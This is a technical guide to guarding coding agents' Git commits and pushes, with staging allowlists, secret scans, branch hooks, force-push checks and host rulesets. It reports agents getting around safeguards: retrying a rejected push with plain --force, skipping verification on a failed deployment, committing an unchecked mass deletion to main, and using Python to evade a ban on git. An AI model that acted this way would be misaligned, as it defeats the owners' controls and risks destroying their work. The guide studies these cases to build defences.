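GitButler, a company that makes a Git client, recommends that the operator choose deliberately what goes into each commit. In an unattended session there is no operator at that moment, so somebody has to make the choice in advance and a program has to enforce it:

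1. Before the work starts, declare which paths the commit may add or change, and separately which files it may delete.
2. Check that the staging area contains no changes. If it does, stop.
3. Stage each file by its explicit path.
4. List every staged file with the kind of change: added, changed or deleted.
5. Refuse the commit if any file on that list falls outside the declaration.
6. Scan the staged contents for secrets, and refuse the commit if the scan finds one.
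7. Commit.
8. Compare the commit with what the earlier steps checked. If they differ, undo the commit before pushing anything.

Step 2 would have caught the 32 deletions. It would also have stopped the accident spikelab described, since a missing index makes every file in the project look deleted. steipete's recipe for new files first clears the staging area with `git restore --staged :/`. This is fine when the agent has the directory to itself, because the command doesn't change files on disk. In a shared directory, it also unstages files that another agent has staged, so stopping is safer.

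A folder name isn't explicit enough for step 3, because `git add src/billing` also stages the deletion of any file missing from that folder unless the agent adds `--no-all`. A harness can pass a long list of files to Git with `--pathspec-from-file`.

The list in step 4 can omit a deletion. When a file disappears from one folder and a similar one appears in another, Git reports a single rename by default, and `git diff --cached --name-only` prints only the new name. If an agent moved a file from `src/shared` into a permitted folder, the list would show the new file but not the deletion. The command `git diff --cached --name-status --no-renames` lists the addition and the deletion separately.

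Deletions need their own list because they are rare and occasionally very large. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined a random sample of 790 commits by Claude Code. The median commit deleted no files and the mean was 3.0, but one commit deleted 1,959, roughly four fifths of all the deletions in the sample. The user may have wanted exactly that, but a rule that requires somebody to declare deletions would have stopped this commit for confirmation while interrupting few ordinary ones.

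A strict deletion rule can cause the opposite error, leaving out a deletion that belongs in the commit. Moving a file means adding it in one place and deleting it in another, and in the worst run of Kumar's project, 6 of 14 finished tickets missed the deletion. The declaration for a move therefore has to list both paths.

Declaring the other paths is usually little work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) collected commits written by agents and found that they changed a median of one file and a mean of 3.95. The largest changed 1,056 files, so a few jobs, such as renaming a function throughout a project, will need a broad pattern or a program-generated list.

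A harness can run steps 2 to 8 as one command that replaces `git commit`. A `pre-commit` hook can also do steps 4 to 6, but an agent can skip it with `--no-verify`. The `prepare-commit-msg` hook, which is meant for editing the commit message, runs even with `--no-verify`, but Git's manual advises against using it as a replacement for `pre-commit`.

### Checking the commit afterward

Step 8 is needed because the staging area can change after the program checks the staged files and before Git commits them. Many teams have a hook that reformats code during `git commit` and stages the result. If that hook uses `git add -u`, it stages every changed file that Git tracks, including another session's work, after the program has approved a shorter list. Another agent in the same directory can also stage extra files by running `git add` between the check and the commit.

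Kumar compares the file names in the commit with the names the agent meant to commit, and doesn't let the agent report success if they differ. This catches an extra file, but not a change inside an expected one. Git can compare the contents too. Before the commit, `git write-tree` prints an ID calculated from the names and contents of everything in the staging area. Afterward, `git rev-parse HEAD^{tree}` prints the corresponding ID for the commit. If the IDs match, the commit records exactly the files the program checked.

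If the hook runs a formatter that changes a permitted file, the ID also changes and causes a false alarm. Running the formatter before step 3 avoids this, because the hook then has nothing left to change. When the IDs differ, `git reset` can remove the commit from the branch without changing the files on disk. Nobody else has received the commit if the agent hasn't pushed it.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison with a different purpose. Ouroboros is an agent that improves its own program through commits, and a panel of models reviews each change first. If the staged files changed during the review, the panel would have approved something other than what gets committed. The harness therefore computes a fingerprint of the staged diff, a short code that changes whenever the diff does, before and after the review, and aborts the commit if the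 two fingerprints differ. Any new edit also cancels earlier approvals.

Ouroboros has a related rule for its subagents, which work in separate directories and can't commit to the main repository. The parent agent checks which paths each subagent touched, verifies a hash of its patch, and makes the commit itself, so two agents never compete for one staging area.

Hope, the longest-running public copy of Ouroboros, made 1,522 reviewed attempts to change itself in 161 days, and reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts. That figure measures the reviewers' strictness. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many commits were stopped because the fingerprint had changed, so it is unclear how often the problem occurs. Their second fingerprint is taken just before the commit, so a formatter that runs during `git commit` could still make a change that it misses. Comparing the IDs afterward would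 catch that change, but only once the commit exists.

### A worked example

Suppose the user's declaration lets the agent repairing invoice dates add or change files in `src/billing/**` and `tests/billing/**`, where `**` means any file at any depth. It allows no deletions. When the agent finishes, six files in the directory differ from the last commit. The agent runs `git add -A`, which stages all six, and the program compares them with the declaration.

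| File | Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/billing/dates.py` | changed | allow | permitted path |
| `tests/billing/test_dates.py` | added | allow | permitted path |
| `.env.local` | added | refuse | outside the permitted paths, and contains a database password |
| `uv.lock` | changed | refuse | outside the permitted paths, but the repair needs it |
| `src/search/ranking.py` | changed | refuse | another session's unfinished work |
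| `src/billing/old_rates.py` | deleted | refuse | permitted path, but nobody declared the deletion |

A single refused file stops the whole commit. The program returns the list to the agent, which can unstage `.env.local` and `ranking.py` and leave both on disk.

The deleted file, `old_rates.py`, was inside `src/billing`, so an allowlist without a separate rule for deletions would have allowed the deletion. If the agent only unstages the deletion, the commit will keep the file, but the file will still be missing from the directory where the agent ran its tests. The tests will then have run on a slightly different program from the one in the commit. The agent should restore the file and rerun the tests, or ask the user whether to delete it.

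Flagging the lockfile is a false alarm, because the commit needs it. A lockfile such as `uv.lock` records the exact version of every outside library a program uses, so that every machine installs the same versions. In this example, the repair depends on a newer release of a date library. If the commit leaves out the lockfile, the build server installs the old release, and the tests that passed on the agent's machine fail there.

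Permanently adding `uv.lock` to the permitted paths would end these false alarms, but it would also let through accidental changes, such as those made when somebody runs a different version of the package manager or when an update command upgrades forty libraries instead of one. A narrower rule would allow a lockfile change only if the task declares which library may change and no other entry differs. A program can check this by comparing the old and new lockfiles, so the agent doesn't have to stop and ask each time.

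Patterns can also match unintended files. A program that only checks whether a path begins with `src/billing` would also accept `src/billing_export/`. A folder pattern accepts any new file in the folder, so if the agent's test run had written `debug.log` into `src/billing`, the log would have passed. Requiring exact names for new files, while allowing changes to any existing file in the folder, would block the log.

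### Who writes the list

The allowlist should be stored where the agent can't edit it, because an agent that can add to the list can commit any file. When the program rejects `uv.lock`, the easiest fix is to add `uv.lock` to the list and try again. An agent could do this in good faith, much as the agent in Anthropic's incident log retried a failed deployment with a flag that skips verification.

Ouroboros has a comparable rule that stops the agent's ordinary editing tools from changing what its creators call governance files. An agent that can run any shell command can usually get around such a block, because its commands can change any file that the user's account can change. To protect the allowlist from such an agent, the harness has to keep it under a different account or on another machine.

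The user knows best what the task is for, but may not know which files it involves. A practical compromise is for the agent to read the code, propose a list of files in its plan, and wait for approval before it starts. People seem to read plans fairly carefully, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands. A list of paths in a plan would probably get more scrutiny than a later request to run `git add`, although nobody has tested this.

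Sometimes the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs a file that isn't on the allowlist, and the user has already left. It can commit the permitted files and leave the rest on disk with a note, but in the lockfile example that would produce a broken commit. It can also stop and wait, which is safe but delays the work overnight. Or a second model can decide whether to extend the list, though it might wrongly infer the user's consent, as Anthropic's classifier sometimes did. Waiting is better for a password file or a deletion, but a rule written in advance can settle whether the agent may commit a lockfile.

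The list can also be too broad to be useful. A user tired of interruptions might add `**`, and the check will then allow everything except deletions. This is a reason to keep false alarms rare, even if that takes a few extra rules.

### Secrets in permitted files

An allowlist checks which files changed, but not what the changes contain. Suppose the agent tests a payment service by typing the company's access key into `src/billing/client.py` and forgets to remove it. The path is permitted and the change is part of the task, so the allowlist allows the commit with the key in it.

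The secret scan in step 6 covers this case. It should read the staged version of each file, because the version on disk may have changed since the agent ran `git add`. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of detector. A specific detector recognizes one provider's keys by a fixed prefix, a known structure or a checksum. A generic detector looks for strings that seem too random to be ordinary text, and uses the surrounding code to classify each one as a password or harmless.

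Specific detectors, which look for individual providers' formats, rarely raise false alarms, but they found only 55.4% of the secrets that GitGuardian counted in 2025. They also miss secrets from new services until somebody writes a detector for each one. Generic detectors find many of the other secrets but also flag harmless strings such as test data. GitGuardian filters out these strings with a machine-learning model and accepts that it will lose some real secrets.

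Some leaks come from files that people commit on purpose. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Popular setup guides for these tools show readers how to paste a key straight into the file. If a user asks an agent to set up such a tool, the agent should commit the configuration file without the key.

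The scan can't replace the path check, because it wouldn't flag a log file, another session's edits or 1,959 deletions. Together, the two checks cover both ways a secret can enter a commit, in an undeclared file or in a line of a declared one. Catching a secret before the push matters because removing it in a later commit doesn't revoke the key. More than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

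### How often Claude Code's commits leak secrets

GitGuardian scanned about 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and identified Claude Code's by the line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. It reports that 3.2% of Claude Code's commits leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate rose to 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits, and then fell to 13 in December, about the same as the human rate.

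The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. The yearly rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the highest monthly rate, which is impossible for an average over the year. The difference can't be explained by one figure counting leaking commits and the other counting secrets. A commit can contain several secrets, so the count of secrets should be higher, but here it is lower.

The yearly figures probably count secrets as well. Dividing the 28.65 million secrets that GitGuardian found by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48%, which matches its 1.5%. Claude Code accounted for 0.4% of the commits and 0.9% of the leaks, or about 33 secrets per 1,000 commits. Of Claude Code's roughly 7.8 million commits, 2.16 million were made in December, at 13 secrets per 1,000. The other eleven months would then have to average about 40 per 1,000, well above the reported peak of 31.

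The two sets of figures must therefore differ in which commits or which secrets they include. GitGuardian removes repositories with abnormal leak rates and filters out likely false positives. Uneven filtering could produce such a gap, but GitGuardian's description of its methods doesn't show whether it did. The comparison groups also differ, since the yearly baseline includes all commits and the monthly one only human commits. The ratios between leak rates are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Claude Code's commits leaked secrets about twice as often as the all-commits baseline over the whole year, and about as often as human commits by the end of it.

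GitGuardian links the decline to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Better models may well have helped, but the rate peaked in July and August, before that release. Claude Code's public commits also grew from 22 in January to over two million in December, so the December rate covers a very different group of users and projects.

Commit size also explains part of the gap. From April onward, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, though the difference had disappeared by the end of the year. At the August peak, 2.4 times as many secrets in twice as many lines works out to only about 1.2 times as many per line. The agents could still be partly at fault, because over-staging can itself make commits longer.

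These data have several other weaknesses:

- Some agent commits have no co-author line and end up in the human group. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) also looked for traces in pull requests and found 24% more agent-assisted commits than messages and account names had revealed. If unlabeled agent commits leak more than human ones, the true gap is wider than GitGuardian's.
- GitGuardian treats a co-authored commit as one that a person made with help. But an agent that runs `git commit` on a user's machine normally does so under the user's name, so the data can't separate unattended sessions from supervised ones.
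- Public repositories may not resemble the private ones where companies run their agents. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones.
- GitGuardian sells secret scanning and benefits if leaks look common. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls its count for the previous year "a vendor measurement, not a census", and points out that detecting a credential doesn't prove that it worked.

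GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as simply a failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and push.

The data's most important limitation for evaluating an allowlist is that they don't separate over-staging from other causes of leaks. A password file staged by `git add .` and a key typed into a source file are counted the same. An allowlist would have stopped only the first, so the leak rates don't show how many leaks it would prevent. They are stronger evidence for the secret scan, which applies to both.

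GitGuardian's monthly series ends in December 2025, before the release of any 2026 models. More recent figures cover how widely developers use agents, but not how often those agents leak secrets. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that the share of commits disclosing AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026 across 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages. Some of that increase may come from developers labeling their commits more often. But even if the agents in these repositories went from leaking secrets at 2.4 times the human rate in August 2025 to leaking them at the human rate in July 2026, their share of the leaks would still have risen from about 1% to about 5%.

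## Branch guards on the agent's machine

A commit with exactly the right files can still go to the wrong branch. In the invoice example, the agent could pass every check on its staged files and then commit the repair to `main`, or to the branch where another agent is redrawing the logo, and Git would accept the commit without a warning.

### How an agent ends up in the wrong place

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository and commit it. At step 2, GPT-5 ran a command to find the repository and change into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent in its current folder, `/app`. The search had probably found no repository, in which case the command succeeds silently without changing folders. GPT-5 took the lack of output to mean that it was in the repository, and wrote every page of the site in `/app`.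 The first error appeared at step 23, when `git add -A` failed because `/app` wasn't a repository.

That error was lucky. If `/app` had belonged to another repository, `git add -A` would have staged the website there, and the agent could have committed it without seeing an error.

The delay in this run was longer than usual, but delays are common. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. In each run, two people marked the decisive error (the one that determined the failure), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign typically came about ten steps later. After half of the decisive errors, the agent had at most one step to correct itself before the run was lost. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, in which the agent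 acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its surroundings.

Those runs cover failures of every kind, and few of them involved Git branches. The models all date from 2025, and the annotators identified the decisive errors in hindsight. Newer models probably make fewer such errors. But checking the current directory at step 2 takes almost no effort, and an unchecked assumption about it can lead to the loss of a whole website at step 23.

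Location errors also seem to be a small share of what goes wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, groups wrong paths, malformed commands and checks run against the wrong target into one category, which was the rarest symptom at 2.87%. Agents corrected about a fifth of these errors themselves, often because the command line reported the problem at once. A commit to the wrong branch triggers no such report, so the analysis may have undercounted such commits.

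Sometimes an agent is right about which branch it is on, and then somebody switches the directory to another branch. In the case from tianpan.co, the user switched it to `main` in a second window. Several agents sharing a directory can do the same to each other, because a directory has only one branch checked out at a time.

An agent's tools can also keep using the old directory after the agent moves to a new one. codescout, a server that edits files for an agent, sets its project folder when it starts. According to codescout's *Git Worktree Support*, when Claude Code moves into a new worktree, the server's editing tools keep writing to the main directory. No error appears because the same path is valid in both places.

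Finally, a commit on the right branch can go to the wrong branch during the push. If the command names no destination, Git takes one from its configuration, and by default it pushes to a remote branch with the same name as the local one. However, when somebody creates `fix-dates` from `origin/main` (the clone's record of the remote `main`), Git sets the remote `main` as the new branch's upstream, or associated remote branch. If the user has set `push.default` to `upstream`, a plain `git push` from `fix-dates` updates `main`. Under the default setting, Git refuses that push because the names differ, but its error message lists two alternative commands, and the first one pushes to `main`.

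### Recording where the agent should be

A branch guard needs something to compare the current state with, so its first stage comes before the agent's first edit. The harness creates a worktree for the task and records three things: the repository, the branch and the base commit from which the work starts. For the invoice repair, the setup takes two commands:

```
git fetch origin
git worktree add --no-track -b fix-dates ../invoice-fix origin/main
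```

The second command creates the branch `fix-dates` at the latest commit on the remote's `main` and checks it out in a new folder, `invoice-fix`. Without the last argument, Git normally starts the branch from whatever the current directory has checked out, which might be another agent's half-finished work. The `--no-track` option keeps `main` from becoming the new branch's upstream. The record then contains the folder's full path, the remote's address, the name `fix-dates` and the ID of the base commit. As with the staging allowlist, the agent shouldn't be able to edit this record.

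Each worktree has its own `HEAD`, Git's record of what is checked out there, so switching branches in one worktree doesn't affect another. Git also refuses to check out a branch that another worktree is using, unless forced, so two agents won't end up on the same branch by accident. Marcus, a system that runs several agents on one project, gives each agent a worktree and a branch named after the agent. At startup, it also deletes any stray `.git` folder above the project. Marcus' *Git Worktree Isolation* explains that worktrees could otherwise branch from the wrong repository.

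Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* promises that edits in one session never touch files in another. This holds only while each session stays in its own folder, and users of the code editor Cursor have reported several ways in which that fails:

- In *Parallel agents writes to the root repository instead of the worktree*, an agent edited the main directory although its instructions confined it to a worktree. The user wanted the editing tools themselves to refuse such writes.
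- A reply in *Worktrees are not working as expected* calls it a known issue that the agent loses track of its worktree and switches back to the main directory.
- In *Agent Windows*, the fault lay with the editor, which dropped the worktree and ran the agent's plan against the base project.

These are individual bug reports, and Cursor may have fixed some of the bugs since. But a worktree cannot confine an agent to its folder. Worktrees of one repository also share their branches and most of their configuration, so an agent can delete or move another agent's branch from its own folder.

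### Checking before a commit

In the second stage, a `pre-commit` hook or the harness compares the current state with the record before every commit. Three commands are enough:

| What to compare | Command | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` | A directory change failed, or the agent has left its worktree |
| Branch | `git symbolic-ref --short HEAD` | The agent or another session has switched branches |
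| Base commit | `git merge-base --is-ancestor <base> HEAD` | The branch doesn't build on the recorded starting point |

If any check fails or returns an unexpected result, the guard blocks the commit and shows the agent the expected and actual results.

For GPT-5's website, a check at commit time would have come too late to save any work, since Git reported a problem at that point anyway. The harness should therefore also compare the folder before the first edit and after every change of directory. The comparison takes a fraction of a second.

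The guard also has to check the folder the agent is working in. In Claude Code, a hook can find the project through a variable, but that variable still points to the main directory after the agent enters a worktree. According to Anthropic, the agent's actual location is in the `cwd` field of the hook's input. A guard that uses the variable would check the branch in the main directory while the agent commits in the worktree.

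Git's `post-checkout` hook helps when an agent's assumption about the current branch is out of date. It runs after every branch switch and receives the old and new `HEAD` commits. It can't prevent the switch, but it can notify the harness, which can then tell the agent that the branch has changed.

The branch comparison sometimes blocks legitimate commits. During a rebase, which replays a branch's commits on top of a newer starting point, Git has no branch checked out, so the guard will refuse if the agent resolves a conflict and tries to commit. Exempting rebases that the harness started would prevent this.

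A guard that refuses a commit is harder to ignore than one that prints a warning and lets the commit go ahead, because a refusal leaves the agent without a commit. Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that agents often ignore warnings. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs.

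Having a second model watch for this kind of error doesn't look promising either. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each was already lost. Even with the task's requirements, the model caught only 28.8% of the lost runs, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures while the agent could still recover. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests and found that they could barely tell right from wrong when asked to review. A single outside message saying "that's wrong" recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that message did not. Most coding errors need a good reviewer to produce that message, but a wrong branch can be detected by comparing two names.

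### The Karakun incident

A commit check works only in repositories set up for it. The August 2026 incident that Karakun's developer described happened in fresh copies that nobody had planned for.

The developer was running Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 in auto mode and asked it for a script to clean up a build configuration file written in YAML, a common format for settings. A bug in the script produced invalid YAML. The agent wrote a test that should have caught the bug, but the test imported the script, and the script ran its whole job whenever it was imported. So the test cloned two real repositories, wrote the broken configuration into both, committed it and pushed it to both `main` branches.

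The agent noticed when the build failed, and it tried to undo the commits in a shallow clone, a copy that contains only the latest commit. `git revert` compares a commit with the one before it to work out what changed, then applies the opposite change. With no earlier commit to compare, Git treated the latest one as having created every file in the project, so undoing it meant deleting them all.

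The revert staged 151 deletions in one repository and 723 in the other. The agent had used the `--no-commit` option, which leaves the result staged so that somebody can inspect it before committing. The agent committed without inspecting anything and pushed to `main` again.

One of these commits started a production deployment at Vercel, a hosting company. The build failed, so Vercel kept the previous version online. If the empty repository had built successfully, it could have replaced the live site, and the developer attributes the outcome to pure luck. The agent eventually made full clones, restored both branches and reported what it had done, but it hadn't checked whether its commits had triggered a deployment.

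Comparing branch names before each commit wouldn't have helped, because the clones were on `main` and the script was written to commit there. A rule against undeclared deletions would have stopped the second round of commits if it had been active in the clones. A harness could also use `git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository` to detect shallow clones and refuse to revert anything in them. Neither measure would have stopped the first push, since the broken configuration was an ordinary change to a single file.

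### Checking before a push

In the third stage, the guard checks where a push is going. It can do this in two places on the agent's machine, but only one would have caught the Karakun test.

A harness hook runs before the agent's command and receives its text. Apache Magpie's agent-guard, for example, inspects `git commit` and `git push` commands and looks up the state of the branch. This works when the agent types `git push origin main`, but a hook that reads commands can't detect what a program will do once it starts. In the Karakun incident, the agent only ran a test, and the push was inside the script that the test imported.

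Git's own `pre-push` hook runs when a `git push` starts, whichever program started it. It also receives the actual destination, after Git has applied all the configuration. For each branch in the push, Git gives the hook one line with four fields: the local branch, its commit, the remote branch and the remote's commit. If the agent runs `git push origin fix-dates:main`, the line looks like this, with the commit IDs shortened:

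```
refs/heads/fix-dates 67890 refs/heads/main 12345
```

The guard reads the third field and refuses the push if that field contains `main` or another protected name. A guard that looked only at the checked-out branch would find `fix-dates` and allow this push. The script has to read every line because one command can push many branches. The guard can also refuse deletions, because the first field contains `(delete)` when a push would delete a remote branch.

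For unattended work, the guard can apply a stricter rule and refuse every destination except the one branch the harness recorded at the start. This also covers release branches that nobody listed. Git also passes the remote's address to the hook, so the guard can compare it with the recorded address.

In the Karakun case, a `pre-push` hook installed only in the developer's existing copies would have been missing from the clones that the test created. By default, Git looks for hooks in a folder inside each repository, and cloning doesn't copy them. The user can instead set `core.hooksPath` in their global Git configuration, so that new clones use the same hook. Git then ignores the hooks in each repository's own folder, so the shared hook has to call them if a project depends on them.

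Karakun's developer also wanted to keep pushing small changes to `main` himself, as the two projects were personal. Git can't distinguish a person from an agent using the same account. But Claude Code and Codex each set an environment variable, a named value that every program passes on to the programs it starts, so the variable is still set when a script several levels down runs the push. The developer's hook refuses a push to `main` when such a variable is set and otherwise does nothing.

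Programs on the same machine can skip local hooks, so a rule that must always hold should be enforced at the repository host. The host can protect `main` and give the agent its own account.

### Force pushes

The push rules so far concern which branch the agent updates. An agent can also damage a permitted branch by force-pushing over somebody else's commits.

Suppose the agent pushed commit B to `fix-dates`, and a colleague then added commit C. Meanwhile, the agent amended B, which created a replacement, B′:

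```
A---B---C      fix-dates on the remote
 \
  B′           fix-dates in the agent's clone
```

Git rejects an ordinary push here because the remote branch contains commits that the agent's branch lacks. With `--force`, the remote branch becomes A–B′, and the colleague's commit disappears from it.

The `--force-with-lease` option is meant to prevent that. The agent's clone records the remote branch's last known position in `origin/fix-dates`, which still points to B. Git allows the push only if the remote branch is still at that position. The branch has moved to C, so Git rejects the push.

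The check gives no protection if anything updates the record before the push. `git fetch` downloads new commits and moves `origin/fix-dates` to C without touching the agent's own branch. Many code editors fetch in the background, and an agent may fetch while investigating. The record then matches the remote, so the push succeeds and discards C, although the agent never looked at it. Schindelin, a Git developer, described this situation on the project's mailing list in 2020, and Git's manual warns that background fetches trivially defeat the protection. Karakun's developer had assumed the option was safe until he tried it after a fetch and the push discarded two commits.

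Adding `--force-if-includes` closes this gap. Git then also checks the reflog, a local log of every commit the agent's branch has pointed to. If C isn't in the history of any entry, the branch has never incorporated it, and Git rejects the push.

| Situation | `--force-with-lease` alone | With `--force-if-includes` |
|---|---|---|
| No fetch since the colleague's push | rejected | rejected |
| Background fetch, C not incorporated | accepted, C lost | rejected |
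| Agent merged C, then rewrote the branch | accepted | accepted |

In the last row, the push can still lose C. The reflog shows that the branch contained C at some point, but the agent may have later dropped it while rewriting, and both options would still let the push through. The second option also has no effect without the first.

An unattended agent has a simpler alternative, because the harness can record the ID of the last commit that it pushed. The command `git push --force-with-lease=fix-dates:<commit> origin fix-dates` succeeds only if the remote branch still points to that commit, so if a colleague has pushed anything to the branch, the agent has to stop and inspect the change. Background fetches don't affect this check because the harness supplies the expected value. Git's manual calls every other form of the option experimental.

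An agent may not stop when it is blocked, though. Two weeks after the first incident, the same developer's agent amended a commit in another repository and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`. Git rejected the push because the clone's record of the remote branch was out of date. The agent immediately tried again with plain `--force`, which skips that check. The push replaced only the agent's own earlier commit, so nothing was lost.

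The developer's hook therefore ignores the agent's push options and checks the reflog itself for the remote's current commit, as `--force-if-includes` would. None of these checks catches an ordinary push that restores commits a person deliberately removed, because it doesn't overwrite anything.

### Testing the Karakun hook

In the developer's earlier experiment, a written rule alone had failed in 2 of 7 runs of the emergency scenario. He ran the same scenario six more times with the hook installed, and each time the agent pushed its fix to a separate branch and stopped for approval.

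The hook also has an override setting that lets the developer approve a single push to `main`. Since the agent could in principle use it too, the developer ran the emergency another twelve times, in three versions. In one, nobody mentioned the setting. In another, the instruction file said only the developer may use it. The last version added that he was on a flight, that the agent had his full authority and that it shouldn't wait. The agent never used the override, and `main` was untouched in all twelve runs. When the agent knew about the override, it mentioned it and left the decision to him.

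These results are encouraging but limited. A working hook refuses every push to `main` that triggers it, which the developer checks separately with 22 tests that run real pushes against throwaway repositories. The eighteen emergency runs measure whether an agent tries to get around the refusal. Eighteen clean runs are compatible with a rate of such attempts of up to about 15%, and the first six alone with up to about 39%. The developer doesn't report how often the agent tried `main` before turning to a branch, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the hook and how much from the agent obeying its instructions.

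All eighteen runs used the same emergency, and the hook's developer also designed the tests. He regards the hook as protection for his machine and recommends protecting the branch at the host before installing anything locally.

### Moving a misplaced commit

If a commit lands on the wrong branch and nobody has pushed it, the repair is quick. Suppose the agent has its own worktree on `fix-dates`, but a failed directory change left it in the main directory, where it committed the repair, X, to `main`:

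```
before                      after

A---B       origin/main     A---B       main, origin/main
     \                           \
      X     main                  X′    fix-dates
```

1. In the main directory, run `git fetch` and then `git branch -r --contains X`. If the second command lists a remote branch, somebody has already pushed the commit, and this method no longer applies.
2. Run `git log --oneline B..main`, which lists everything that the local `main` has beyond B. If it shows anything other than X, stop, because somebody else's unpushed work is there too.
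3. In the agent's worktree, run `git cherry-pick X`. This creates a copy of the commit, X′, on `fix-dates`. It works across folders because worktrees share their commits.
4. Run the tests there, since the two branches may contain different code.
5. Back in the main directory, run `git reset --keep B`, which moves `main` back to B.

The copy comes first so that a branch always contains the work. The reset uses `--keep` because the main directory may hold a person's uncommitted changes. Git stops if the reset would overwrite any of them, whereas `git reset --hard` would discard them.

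When the agent has the directory to itself and the task has no branch yet, two commands are enough. `git switch -c fix-dates` creates the branch at X without changing any files, and `git branch -f main B` moves `main` back. If the guard refused the commit, the edits are still uncommitted, and `git switch -c fix-dates` alone carries them to the new branch.

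## Limits enforced by the repository host

A commit on the wrong branch is easy to move while it exists on only one machine. Once it reaches `main` on the host, colleagues may build on it and a deployment may start. The host is the last place to reject the commit before that happens, and a rule set there applies to every push, whichever machine or program it comes from.

Local guards don't cover every push. Karakun's developer notes that a tool that pushes through a Git library, without running the `git` command, never triggers the `pre-push` hook. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by using Git from a Python script. A host rule applies even if the agent forgets it or disagrees with it. It also refuses pushes like these, because it checks the change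 to the branch regardless of the command behind it.

Karakun's developer argues that pull requests, even ones GitHub merged automatically once tests passed, would have stopped both rounds of bad commits, because neither the invalid YAML nor the emptied repositories would have passed. This is plausible, since the builds did fail, but it depends on which rules the owner switches on.

### Protected branches and rulesets

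On GitHub, an owner can protect a branch with a branch protection rule or with a ruleset, the newer and more flexible form. A new branch protection rule blocks only force pushes and deletion of the branch, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Both of the bad commits in the Karakun incident arrived by ordinary push, so a rule with the default settings would have let them in. The owner has to add the settings that matter for an agent:

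| Setting | What GitHub then refuses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Require approved pull requests | Direct pushes, and merges without enough approvals | Commits added after the approval |
| Require status checks | Merges while a required check is failing or missing | A check that reports "skipped" or "neutral", which counts as passing |
| Restrict who can push | Pushes from accounts that aren't on the list | Pushes from administrators |

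The owner can close the first gap by cancelling approvals whenever the changes differ from what the reviewer approved, or by requiring someone other than the person who pushed the latest version to approve it.

Any account with write access can set the result of any status check, so an agent with that access could in principle report its own tests as passed. The owner can prevent this by naming the one app whose results count.

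A check can also pass on two branches separately but fail once both are merged, for example when one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. GitHub's strict setting catches this by requiring each branch to include the latest `main` before it merges, but it causes more builds.

Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, and when rules overlap, it can be hard to tell which one applies. Multiple rulesets can apply together, and GitHub enforces the most restrictive setting, as Microsoft's *Create and manage repository rulesets* explains. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires rulesets for all new projects.

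A push ruleset limits which files may enter the repository, on any branch. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, it can refuse changes by path, file extension, path length or file size, and it covers every fork (a copy of the repository under another account). *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) gives an example that blocks changes to `.github/workflows/*`, the folder that defines the automatic tests. Without such a rule, an agent could make a failing test pass by editing the instructions for running it.

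An agent can't override a push ruleset with `-f`, but like `.gitignore`, the ruleset misses any file its author didn't think of. Push rulesets also apply only to private and internal repositories. Protected branches require a paid plan on private repositories, so a developer with a free private repository has to rely on local hooks.

### Push protection for secrets

GitHub's push protection scans the contents of files in a push before accepting it and blocks the push if it finds a supported type of secret. GitHub's *Command line push protection* tells the user to remove the secret from the branch or follow a link to the options for allowing the push. If an agent deletes the secret in a new commit, the push will still include the earlier commit that contains it, so the agent has to rewrite that earlier commit. The error message lists at most five secrets, so a branch with more than five may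 take several attempts.

In InfoQ's *GitHub push protection* (2023), two GitHub product managers said that the feature blocks only the types of secrets it can detect with few false positives. GitGuardian, which sells a competing product, criticizes this limit in *GitHub push protection enhancing open source security with limitations to consider*. Like other detectors that look for known formats, push protection can miss many secrets, such as a database password that somebody made up. Owners can add patterns for their own secrets, according to GitHub's *What is push protection?*.

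Push protection also does not block a secret that already has an open or closed alert in the repository. If a key leaked last year and still works, an agent can copy it into a new file and push it.

By default, anyone with write access can override a push protection block by choosing one of three reasons, according to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations* (2024). "It's used in tests" and "It's a false positive" each create a closed alert, while "I'll fix it later" creates an open one. GitHub records the override and emails the people responsible. An agent with write access can also override a block, and it could mistake a live key for test data. For unattended work, the owner should limit overrides to named people.

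### Giving the agent its own account

All these rules depend on which account is pushing. An agent on a developer's machine normally uses the developer's credentials, so GitHub treats the agent as the developer.

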